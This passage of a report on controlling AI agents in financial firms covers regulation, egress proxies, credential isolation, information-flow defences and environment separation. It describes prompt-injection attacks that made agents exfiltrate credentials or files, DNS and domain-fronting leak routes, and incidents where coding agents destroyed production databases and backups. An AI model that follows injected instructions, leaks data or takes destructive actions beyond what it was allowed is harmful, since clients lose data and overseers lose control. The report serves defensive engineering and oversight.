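Singapore has gone further than the Financial Stability Board by setting dates. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on firms' capabilities and controls over an AI system's life cycle on 7 October 2028. The authority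 can count a breach of its guidelines against a firm when it assesses the firm's risk, though a breach is not in itself an offence.

Firms in Singapore have had practical material since March 2026, when the authority published a handbook with case studies, written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. A firm building an agent now has little reason to wait until 2028 to add controls, since Guda and colleagues found that they can cost more to add later.

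The United Kingdom is relying on existing law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, told a parliamentary committee in October that its priority was to use its existing powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. It also plans a framework for AI agents that covers their identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions.

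*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes further FCA guidance from November. In it, the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The company behind such an agent must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. Adding a payment tool to an agent that only answered questions could therefore change the company's legal position as well as its technical risk.

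### What the industry objected to

Financial firms mostly accepted the controls in the Financial Stability Board's draft but argued about how much choice they should keep. The board's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists national banking associations, insurers' groups and AI standards organisations among the respondents.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026, endorses containment, least privilege and dual authorisation for some actions. The bank proposes that firms decide when an agent must stop or ask based on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on people outside the firm, and that some actions be prohibited. This approach resembles the risk-based triggers in the board's final text. The bank also objected to describing agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase the board later dropped. Because many others also responded, these similarities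 do not show that the bank's letter caused either change.

JPMorgan Chase objected to "overly prescriptive technical approaches". It asked that the practices not be read as requiring a uniform set of controls for every agent, or any specific technical control in all cases. It argued that agents differ greatly in what they can reach and do, and that tools and standards are still developing. These are fair reasons not to prescribe a particular product or network design, but weaker reasons not to prescribe a result, such as an agent that cannot release its own payments, because a firm can achieve and test that result with technology that predates agents.

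Because an agent chooses its own actions, JPMorgan Chase recommended that firms check each action the agent proposes, in what circumstances and under whose authority, as well as which systems the agent's account may enter. At the wealth manager, such a check could let the agent read a client's holdings while answering her email, but stop it from reading her former husband's. The bank also recommended keeping records that trace each material action back to the person who authorised it, even when one agent has passed the work to another.

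The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms through member bodies in Europe, Asia and North America, supported the draft overall but feared that supervisors would turn its examples into requirements. It wanted the board to present the case studies and named security frameworks as illustrations only. Although the draft was explicitly non-binding, the fear is reasonable because an examiner may well ask why a firm has skipped an item on an official list.

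GFMA's most technical objection concerned micro-segmentation, which divides a network into very small zones, with rules for the traffic between them, to stop an intruder in one system from moving to others. GFMA argued that this is hard to do in a large network. Legitimate traffic still has to flow, which can leave gaps, and a mistaken rule can interrupt a service. GFMA asked that firms be allowed to show that they control an intruder's movement by other means, such as access controls and monitoring.

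The draft had listed micro-segmentation only as one of the measures that network security "may include", and only for the most valuable systems. The objection is also weaker for an agent than for a whole bank, because a firm can put the agent in one restricted zone, with routes to the few systems it needs, without redesigning the rest of its network.

GFMA also opposed any wording that would require human oversight in every case. For low-risk internal uses, it preferred automated controls, alerts and independent testing to manual reviews that add nothing. It suggested that business teams might test and monitor such uses themselves, without the *second line* (the risk and compliance staff who check the business independently). This arrangement is sensible for a tool that summarises policy documents. But it removes a division of duties, and if the business team alone decides which uses are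 low-risk, it can exempt itself from the second line's check.

Both respondents complained that firms depend on suppliers for information. JPMorgan Chase wanted policymakers to set minimum control and transparency requirements for companies that sell agents. GFMA said that financial firms may lack the bargaining power to obtain such terms by contract. It added that each model provider has its own guardrails, logs and control interfaces, so a firm using several providers may have to build its security separately for each. Under DORA, a European bank remains responsible despite these difficulties.

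Differences between providers give firms a practical reason to put their main limits in systems they own. An egress proxy or an order system's permission check works the same way with any model. Firms can do less of this with a hosted assistant such as Copilot.

### What firms report doing

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. Legal 500 reports that 84 of the 105 firms that completed the full survey (80%) had deployed agents. Most of them used agents to support decisions that people make and carry out. The 80% figure is far above the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 52%, which included pilots, but the two surveys asked different firms different questions. The UK results describe only the firms that took part.

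When a person carries out the decision, the firm already has a basic division of duties, because the agent cannot complete the transaction. That division does not ensure that the person examines the agent's proposal, and it does not protect the client records the agent reads. A firm whose agents only advise can postpone some payment controls, but not controls on outbound traffic.

*AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA found that many firms still invest too little in governance. Some firms added governance only after deploying a system, and others did not adapt their monitoring as the system changed. By contrast, one firm had set up an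 independent panel to review proposed uses before launch. Firms that volunteer for a regulator's testing scheme are probably more careful than average, so these weaknesses may be more common at other firms.

JPMorgan Chase gives the fullest account by a single bank, but its letter describes a design and includes no results. The bank says it is "building today to support more advanced agentic AI capabilities in the future". It added that many practices for governing agents are still new and that the industry has not applied them uniformly. The bank is arguing for flexible guidance, so it has an interest in calling the practices immature, but the FCA has made similar observations.

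The Financial Stability Board's final text contains a rare account of a firm's own test. DIGIT reports that testers at a large life insurer found they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT does not report what stopped these attempts, or whether anything did. The test would be good evidence for the insurer's controls if a permission check blocked the attempts, but not if they failed by chance, for example because a file was missing.

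None of these sources gives the number of firms that run an allowlist, keep production credentials out of test environments or require a second approver for an agent's payments. The FCA's planned reports of near-misses may supply better evidence, because they would cover both cases where a control worked and cases where it failed. They would also be firmer evidence than Reuters's November account of the banks, which relied on unnamed sources.

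## How is an agent's outbound traffic limited?

A firm limits an agent's outbound traffic by closing every route out of the agent's machine except one and checking what passes through it. It needs several checks because each can examine only part of a request. At the wealth manager, for example, the agent may request a fund price from a vendor and then, prompted by the stranger's hidden line, send a client's holdings to an outside web page. The firm must allow the first request and block the second, though both are ordinary web requests from the same program.

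### From the sandbox to the vendor

The agent runs in a sandbox that has no direct route to the internet. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its own tools, describes how to build one. The firm runs the agent in a container, an isolated compartment on a server, with networking switched off so that the agent can't connect directly to any other machine. The agent can send traffic out only through a local socket connected to an egress proxy outside the container. A firm that rents cloud servers can get a similar result by putting the agent on a private network with no internet gateway and a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy.

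A firm still needs this step even if it configures the agent's software to use the proxy. Most programs obey that setting, but Anthropic warns that some ignore it and connect directly. The sandbox blocks those direct connections, but it does not examine requests that leave through the socket, so the price request and the theft both reach the proxy.

The sandbox also restricts only the software inside it. *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Anthropic moved the local tool servers for its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, out of the agent's virtual machine, partly because some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. A tool server uses the network access of the machine it runs on, so the firm has to restrict that machine's access as well.

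To reach the vendor by name, a program first looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of numeric addresses. The lookup can leak data even if no connection follows. An attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain can make the agent look up a name in that domain that contains the client's holdings, and the query delivers them to him. Lookups fail inside Anthropic's container, and the proxy looks up the names it permits instead. A firm that allows lookups in the sandbox should use a server that answers only for names on the allowlist. This control cannot stop a connection made directly to a numeric address, so the firm still needs the closed network.

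The proxy checks each requested host against its allowlist, so it forwards the price request and refuses the request for the stranger's page. An ordinary proxy relies on the host name that the agent's software supplies and cannot read the encrypted connection that follows, so its logs show that the agent contacted the vendor but not what the agent sent. This also makes possible *domain fronting*, in which a program names a permitted host when it opens the connection and requests a different one inside the encryption. A proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic can catch the mismatch, and can also check which page the agent requests and whether the agent is reading or writing. However, such a proxy makes certificates harder to manage, and because it handles clients' data in readable form, it needs as much protection as the client database.

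An allowlist may contain entries that nobody at the firm chose. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag, an agent that works in the messaging service Slack and is still in public beta, describes a proxy that blocks every host by default, but a new environment already permits a set of software download sites and developer services. Traffic to GitHub, the code-hosting site, goes through a different proxy with its own rules. A bank should review the preset entries before relying on the default block.

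An agent should request client records from the database over a private connection, not the internet. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes tunnels that link an agent to services inside a firm's network. A private connection keeps outsiders away from the database, but it doesn't limit which records the agent reads. It can also give the agent an indirect route to the internet, because an internal mail server or reporting tool may have internet access. Internal destinations therefore need an allowlist too, and IMDA suggests one for the tool servers that an agent may contact.

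Firms should permanently block agents from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a program can often collect temporary credentials for the server it runs on. Ordinary software depends on this service, but an agent that reached it could act with all of the server's permissions. Claude Tag's proxy blocks the service and other private addresses even when an administrator allows every public host. The block does not protect credentials left in files.

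A decrypting proxy can also search each request for account numbers, client names or a canary record, a fake client whose details should never appear outside the database. The search would catch the stolen holdings in plain text, even on their way to a permitted host, but it could miss them if the agent had encoded or paraphrased them. Anthropic also uses a small, fast model to check what tools return before it reaches the agent's model. It accepts some delay because, once a poisoned result has steered the agent, the log shows only a successful and authorised call.

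The proxy should write its log to storage that the agent's account cannot alter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that firms record at least who started the task, which agent ran it, the tool and destination, any approval or refusal, and the result. It also recommends redacting sensitive content, since a complete log of requests would duplicate client data. JPMorganChase wants runtime records to be tamper-evident, so that any later change can be detected. The log should also include blocked requests, because a blocked request to an unfamiliar site may be the firm's only sign of an attack.

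Isolating an agent can hide its activity from the firm's other defences. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their endpoint security software, which checks staff computers for suspicious behaviour, could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### Why credentials stay outside the sandbox

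The price vendor expects a key with every request. If the firm stores the key in the sandbox, the agent can read it, and anyone who steers the agent can ask the agent for it. Anthropic recommends that the agent send its request to the proxy without a key. The proxy then checks the request, adds the key and forwards the request to the vendor. In Claude Tag, the proxy takes the key from a separate store, and administrators can restrict the key's use to one host, one section of a site or read-only requests.

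In a February 2026 test by Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences check for text that conflicts with the user's wishes, but here the user had supplied the instructions herself. A test of one prompt can't establish how often such attacks succeed, but it does show why a firm shouldn't rely on the model to protect credentials it can read. Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the transfer, as would running the agent in a sandbox that didn't contain the file.

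A tool gateway can do the same job without decrypting traffic. The agent calls a tool such as "get price", and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. Somebody has to build each tool, but it can apply business rules, such as accepting only a valid fund code. According to Anthropic's announcement, Rogo, an AI company serving institutional finance, is building an analyst agent on a service that adds credentials at the network boundary. No results are available yet.

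An agent can still use a key that is hidden from it, because the proxy adds the key to any request that fits its rules, including one prompted by injected text. People can also gain access through the agent. Everyone in a Slack channel where Claude Tag works can use the accounts connected to that channel, so a trainee could ask for records that she cannot open herself. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one resource. It also reminds firms that they need to be able both to stop a task and to cancel its credential, because doing one may leave the other active.

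### An allowlist for the wealth manager

A list of host names would leave most of these choices open. The wealth manager's list could look like this, with invented limits.

| Destination | Method | Data permitted | Rate limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, through the firm's own account | Send text for processing; no file uploads | Instructions, email text and one client's holdings, with names and account numbers replaced by tokens | 30 requests a minute | Technology team |
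| Price vendor | Read only | Fund codes | 10 requests a minute, 1,000 bytes each | Investment data team |
| Client records, by private connection | Read only | The record of the client whose email the agent is handling | 1 client per email | Client data team |
| Email system, by private connection | Create drafts; no sending | A reply to the client's address on file | 1 draft per email | Client service team |
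| Order system, by private connection | Create proposals; no release | Client number, fund code and number of units | 2 proposals per email | Dealing desk |
| Anywhere else | None | None | None | Security team, which rules on additions |

The network proxy can enforce the limits on destinations, request size and requests per minute. Enforcing the limits in the permitted data column mostly requires a tool gateway, because only software that can interpret the request can distinguish a fund code from a client's surname.

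Each entry's owner has to justify it and review it when the service changes. For example, if an update gives a read-only connector a new action or destination, OpenAI advises firms to block the addition until the owner has reviewed it.

The person using the agent should not be able to extend the list of allowed domains alone. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code asks the user to confirm each new domain the agent requests, which may suit a programmer at her own desk. But an adviser with a client waiting has a strong reason to click "yes" and little ability to judge an unfamiliar address.

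### How an approved service can carry data out

An allowlist of destinations doesn't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's account at an allowed destination. Anthropic learned this from an outside report on Claude Cowork, whose allowlist had to include Anthropic's own servers. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's servers were on the allowlist.

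Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything the service can do, including functions nobody considered. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The allowlist proxy that Anthropic had built itself had failed, while its established isolation software had worked. A bank that writes its own proxy should test it at least as thoroughly as the products it buys.

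Email raises the same problem. The network proxy allows traffic to the mail system but doesn't check who receives the message. The mail tool can restrict drafts to the client's address on file and remove remote images and links. In messaging services, a channel may already include outsiders. When one company shares a Slack channel with another, Claude Tag can use the accounts attached directly to that channel on behalf of the other company's staff. Anthropic tells administrators to remove any accounts they don't want used this way. It also warns that restricting a credential to one channel does not confine what the agent has learned, since notes it saves from public channels are available across the workspace. A contract with the mail or messaging company can govern storage, staff access and breach reports, but it cannot help once the agent has sent a client's details to the wrong person.

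Shared cloud storage most resembles the Cowork case, because the same host may serve both the firm's folders and an attacker's. The firm should restrict the connection to its own account, switch off public links and let the agent write only to folders that outsiders cannot open. Its contract can also specify where the provider keeps files, who can open them and when the provider deletes them.

A web search sends the query to the search company before anyone opens a result. If the agent searches for a client's name, employer and portfolio size, it has disclosed all three to that company. Software can remove names and figures from queries, or the agent can search in a separate session with no client data. Another limit, suggested by Meta's guidance for a travel assistant, is to let an agent open only addresses returned by trusted sources and none that it has composed itself. That limit would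 have stopped the agent from opening the stranger's page, whose address it had to build from the client's details. The firm can also negotiate how long the search company keeps queries and what it does with them.

The largest legitimate flow goes to the outside model provider. OpenAI notes that prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may go to the provider for processing even when the agent's software runs on the firm's own servers. An allowlist can't block this flow, because the agent needs the connection. The firm can send fewer fields and replace names with tokens, as Guda and colleagues did. IMDA describes a stricter design at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose agent runs a monthly payroll. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure hardware environment, which does the calculations and gives the agent only reference numbers and the reasons for any problem. This works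 for payroll because the rules are fixed, but an agent that answers clients' questions about their portfolios needs to read more of the data.

The rest depends on the contract. IMDA advises firms to agree terms on security and data protection with outside providers, and to ask for logs of tool calls and narrowly limited keys. If a provider cannot offer these, IMDA suggests using a different product or reducing access to sensitive data. JPMorganChase wants to see how vendors use its data and to be able to have it removed from training. The Financial Stability Board's June draft also includes transparency and supply chains among the third-party risks to manage. A product's features can conflict with these terms, so firms should check each product against them. Claude Tag, for example, keeps transcripts of its sessions, so Anthropic does not offer it to organisations with its zero-data-retention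 arrangement.

### What a rate limit gives, and to whom

IMDA recommends rate limits to prevent excessive use of tools, and these limits also slow down theft. Suppose an attacker finds a way to hide client data in requests to the price vendor and can read what arrives there. The wealth manager has 10,000 client records of 400 bytes each, or 4 MB in total. At 1,000 bytes a request and 10 requests a minute, copying every record takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, whereas without a limit it might take seconds.

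The delay is useful only if the firm is monitoring the traffic. If the agent normally requests 60 prices a day and an alert is set to go off at 120, an attacker working at full speed would trigger it after 12 minutes, with 300 records taken, or 3% of the total. The other 9,700 would be safe if the alert also closed the route, but all of them would be gone if it only sent a message that an employee read the next morning.

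Small changes can invalidate this calculation. If the attacker compressed the records to a quarter of their size, copying them would take 100 minutes. If the firm ran 20 copies of the agent, each with its own allowance, copying would take 20 minutes, so the limit should apply to the route as a whole. An attacker who stayed at 60 requests a day could finish in 67 days without ever triggering the alert.

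A rate limit cannot protect a single valuable record. A 400-byte record fits within one permitted request of 1,000 bytes, so an agent could send out a celebrity's holdings in its first request. Only a control that acts on the first request can help, such as a gateway that accepts only valid fund codes. A limit on reading is also stronger than a limit on sending, because an agent that can open only one client's record per email never has 10,000 records to send.

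### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. JPMorganChase similarly asks that data carry labels describing its sensitivity and permitted uses, and that these be enforced wherever the data travels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how such labels can work for an agent. One label lists the people allowed to read the data, and another records whether it came from a trusted source.

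The labels carry over when the agent combines data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. If any source is untrusted, the whole result is untrusted.

Software outside the model then applies two rules. The first lets the agent send data only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it. At the wealth manager, only the client and her adviser may read her holdings, so the software allows a reply to her and blocks a request to the stranger's page, whatever the hidden line said. The second rule blocks actions with real consequences, such as a payment, if untrusted text influenced the decision.

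This second rule can stop an agent from doing much, because everything the model writes after reading an outside email counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues built FIDES to reduce this problem. It stores the email under a label such as "email 1", and the main model plans its steps without reading the text. When the plan depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools reads the email and can answer a narrow question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker very little room to pass instructions to the main model.

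CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, makes a similar separation. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks each call against the firm's rules before making it. An instruction injected into the untrusted text can corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the program.

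The security results are strong, and most come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and plants attacks in the material they read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design, ELBA, on the Slack tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks with every model tested, even without extra policies, which suggests that the separation itself provided most of the protection. ELBA also lets the model that reads untrusted text call some tools, with labels limiting its choices afterwards. In Costa and colleagues' test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded once the rules were on.

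This security greatly reduces how much legitimate work the agent completes. With no attack under way, the unprotected agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. Applying the rules to that agent cut the figure to 37.5%, and FIDES raised it to 52.5%, still little more than half the unprotected rate.

Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, so a rule that forbids the agent to obey untrusted text will block these tasks as well as attacks. They classify about 44% of the banking tasks as ones where the steps depend on the content the agent reads. A better model would therefore help only up to a point. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's score rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, where such dependence is rarer.

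The same conflict arises at the wealth manager, because a client's email asking to sell part of her bond fund is an outside instruction that the firm wants the agent to follow. If the firm labels all email untrusted, the agent cannot release an order based on it, but could still propose one for the adviser to approve. Labelling email from verified client addresses as trusted would allow more automation, but the agent could then also act on instructions from anyone who had taken over a client's mailbox.

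*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with newer models on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Across the two defences, models completed between 26% and 67% of tasks when not under attack, and at most 6.4% of attacks succeeded. Without any defence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of tasks when not under attack, and between 35% and 50% of attacks succeeded. Because completion rates varied so widely, a bank should measure how much a defence reduces task completion with its own model and tasks. It should also be careful with scores for tasks completed under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of a bill, so the agent would fail even if it ignored the attack.

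Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers the data an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from its behaviour. If the agent looks up a particular fund's price only when a client holds it, the price vendor may learn from the request alone that a client holds the fund. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing or size of messages. An attacker can still corrupt the content of a permitted message, for example by making a summary come out empty.

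Labels are also hard to maintain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how they spread until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. It suggests human approval for some decisions, and treats labels as an addition to least privilege. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that existing methods can be too slow for agents that must respond quickly, and that firms lack sound principles for relaxing a label when it is safe. A firm with one agent and six allowlist entries will probably get more from a strict tool gateway than from labelling all its data.

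### Meta's simpler rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can do within one session, without using labels. An agent may have at most two parts of the lethal trifecta: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval.

The wealth manager's agent needs to read outside text, access private records and communicate externally, but the firm can divide its work so that no task combines all three. When the agent handles client email, it reads outside text and private records, so it may only prepare drafts and proposals for the adviser. When it researches funds on the web, it can send requests freely but has no client data. Meta allows an agent to switch during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability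 to communicate externally before it opens internal records. The switch has to be one-way, because any malicious text from the web is still in the model's context.

Anyone can check Meta's rule on paper before building the agent, whereas information-flow control needs special software and a label for every source. But the rule is cruder. FIDES can let an agent send a harmless message after reading private data, if the labels permit it. Under Meta's rule, if the agent has also read outside text, it must wait for a person to approve even a harmless message.

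Meta does not say how much work this blocks or delays, but a firm can estimate it. If the wealth manager's agent drafted 150 replies a day and an adviser spent two minutes checking each one, the checks would take five hours a day. If advisers now write the replies themselves, they may already spend that long on them, and the agent would save less time than the firm had hoped.

Meta intends the rule to last until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions. Models have improved but cannot yet do this reliably. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in one benchmark, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Following the rule also does not prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a request without reading it. Anthropic reports that Claude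 Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but the company also saw the alert fatigue that IMDA expects.

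## How are development, test and production kept apart, and client data kept apart within them?

A firm keeps its environments apart by preventing anything in development or test from reaching production, even when somebody makes a mistake. An egress proxy cannot do this, because a command that wipes a client database doesn't have to leave the firm's network. Production also needs boundaries between clients' data, because one agent may work for hundreds of clients in a day, some of whom may be competitors.

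### What has to be separate

| Item | What each environment needs | What can happen if two environments share it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Its own cloud account and administrators | A command meant for test changes production |
| Networks | Its own zone, with no route from development or test into production | Test software connects to a live server |
| Credentials | Keys that only its own systems accept | A test agent opens live records |
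| Databases | Its own database and storage | Deleting test data deletes live data too |
| Agent memory | Its own store of saved notes | A real client's details turn up in a test session |
| Tool connections | A tool list that leads only to its own systems | "Get holdings" returns real holdings in test |
| Logs | Its own log store | Developers read client data in production logs, or test events hide a real alert |

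A single item shared between test and production can undo every other separation between them. On Monday, while investigating a live fault, the wealth manager's developer added the production database's address and password to the file that sets which services the test agent calls. She fixed the fault but forgot to remove them. During a test run on Thursday, the agent called its "clear notes" tool, which used that connection and wiped real clients' notes.

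The firm had a separate test database, but the tool never contacted it. Separate accounts didn't help either, because the password belonged to a production account. The network boundary should have blocked the call, but the firm had opened a route from the developer's laptop so she could investigate Monday's fault. The test log recorded a successful routine clean-up.

The agent could not easily have told the live database from a test one, because it sees only the name of a tool and the text that comes back, and a good test database has the same tables. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the storage, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the mistake is not unique. Antipov (2026), in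 *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed the database.

The firm can set the production database to refuse every connection from outside the production network, which enforces a limit that telling the agent to check first does not. Each environment can also issue credentials to the agent at start-up, so that nobody needs to keep a password in a file.

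### How a change reaches production

Suppose the wealth manager wants its agent to handle switches, in which a client sells one fund to buy another. The agent needs a new tool, permission to create paired orders, and extra lines in its *system prompt*, the firm's standing instructions to the model. The firm must also add its switching policy to the retrieval store. Any of these changes can alter what the agent does, and so can a new model version, so the firm should release them as carefully as program code. It gives the whole set one release number, such as 14, and records which model version, prompt, tools, permissions and documents belong to it.

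The developer builds release 14 using invented client data. A colleague who did not write it compares it with release 13 line by line. The permissions need the closest reading, because one changed word can turn "create orders" into "release orders". The same files then go unedited to test and, after approval, to production. Each environment supplies its own addresses and credentials.

An agent should not deploy changes to production itself. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company whose agent resolves about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer. Dayos doesn't let the agent handle production deployments, security changes or permission changes, which together make up about 10% of requests.

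The firm can also limit the harm from a bad release by starting small. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave agentic coding assistants only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, it built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools before extending the assistants to other agencies. The wealth manager could start with one adviser's clients.

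If release 14 causes problems, the firm should restore all of release 13, including its prompt and tools. Nobody has tested an old prompt with new tools, and Knight Capital's release went wrong because some servers ran old code while others ran new code. Restoring the files does not cancel orders the agent has already placed. It also doesn't remove notes that release 14 saved to memory, so each note should carry the number of the release that wrote it.

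IMDA recommends grading changes by risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model version or more autonomy may need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. Even a short prompt edit can be risky. For example, adding "act promptly on clear instructions" could stop the agent from asking a client what they meant.

Documents in the retrieval store change more often than code and also need version control. Guda and colleagues' software discards policies that are unapproved or not in effect on the day, then chooses the highest remaining version. It also checks the document's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It writes the document's number, hash and retrieval time into the case record, so an auditor can find the exact wording behind a decision.

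Without such a check, an agent may rely on whichever version of a document the search returns. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, found that its agent gave inaccurate answers when the store held several versions of a document, some expired. According to IMDA, the company fixed this by recording each document's version and expiry date and passing only current ones to the agent, rather than changing the agent.

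### When the provider updates the model

A firm that rents its model does not control every change to its agent. Providers commonly offer a general model name, which points to whatever version is current, and a dated name, which points to one fixed version. If the agent uses the general name, its behaviour can change when the provider updates the model, even if the firm has released nothing. Production should therefore use the dated name, and the contract should require the provider to give notice of changes to the filters and other software it runs around the model.

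A dated model version lasts only until the provider retires it. The firm then has to treat the replacement as a new release and test it with the existing prompt and tools, because wording that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. For example, a line in the prompt might have made the old version ask what an instruction such as "keep 40 in the bonds" meant, while the new one sells without asking. Testers should compare the tool calls as well as the replies, since the two versions can write similar emails but place different orders.

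After the retirement date, the wealth manager cannot go back to the old version, so it needs either a second model it has already tested or advisers who can take over the drafting.

Even a fixed version of a model can respond differently to the same request. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on AI agents in asset management, warns that this can happen even when the model's *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, is set to zero. It attributes the differences to rounding in the arithmetic, the way the provider groups requests, and the hardware.

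A single successful run of a test therefore proves little, and IMDA advises firms to repeat tests and vary the inputs slightly. If a new version misreads one instruction in 50, a trial of 20 emails has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing the fault. The firm would need about 150 emails for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Access to production, and recovery

When something breaks in production, staff usually need only to read the data there. A *read-only copy* is a second database that receives every change from the live one but rejects commands to alter data. An engineer, or an agent helping her, can search it without risk to the original. The copy still contains real client data, so it belongs inside production, behind the same egress limits. It is no substitute for a backup, because it repeats any deletion in the live database within seconds.

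Production credentials should expire. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority last only for a set time or session and that the agent be unable to pass it on. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token PocketOS's agent found was meant for a limited function. The token would have been useless to the agent if it had expired when that job was done.

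Sometimes an engineer has to change live data quickly. Suppose the wealth manager's order system jams on a Friday afternoon. The engineer requests write access, giving the incident number, and a colleague approves. The system grants access that expires after an hour and records every command, and the firm reviews the record on Monday. Under this arrangement, the developer's password would have stopped working long before her test run on Thursday. An agent should not be able to request emergency access, and it should not run inside the engineer's session, where it would have all the engineer's temporary access.

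*Deletion protection* is a setting that blocks deletion until somebody turns it off. Alexey Grigorev added it after losing the database of DataTalks.Club, a site he runs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how he used Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds or destroys whole sets of servers from a written description. He was setting up a second website on the same infrastructure but forgot to upload Terraform's *state file*, a list of everything that exists, so the agent created duplicates.

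Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates to remove and then uploaded the file. The agent instead used Terraform to destroy everything the file described, including both websites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he was relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day.

Grigorev also scheduled regular tests of restoring the database, and he now runs destructive commands himself after reading the agent's plan. Deletion protection would probably have stopped this command, but an agent with administrator rights could turn that protection off to reach its goal.

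Backups need the same separation from the agent. A firm can keep them in a separate account where production can add files but cannot delete any until a fixed period has passed. Techzine reported that PocketOS's most recent restore point was months old, that staff had to rebuild records by hand, and that the company could not fully recover the more recent data. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, reported that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. In the case that Antipov reported, backups saved only part of the data. The speed of recovery also matters. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, puts the PocketOS outage at 30 hours.

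A financial firm's restored database may also not match its brokers' and clients' records. If the wealth manager backs up at midnight and loses its database at four in the afternoon, the restored copy lacks 16 hours of instructions and trades. The trades still happened, so staff have to rebuild the records from brokers' confirmations and clients' emails before the agent can safely work again.

### Which client data may enter test

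European firms already have to disguise most client data they hold outside production, and any firm has practical reasons to do so. Many more people can usually open a test system than a live one. If the test agent uses an outside model, every client record it reads also goes to the model's provider.

| Test data | How the firm makes it | Realism | Risk that someone identifies a client |
|---|---|---|---|
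| Synthetic | People or software invent the clients | Correct formats, but only the oddities that somebody thought to include | Very low if the firm writes the rules by hand; higher if a model learned from real records and can repeat them |
| Masked | Software removes or replaces identifying details in real records | High for balances and trading histories, lower for emails | Moderate, because the remaining details may point to one person |
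| Copied | The firm duplicates live records unchanged | Highest | Certain, because the records name the clients |

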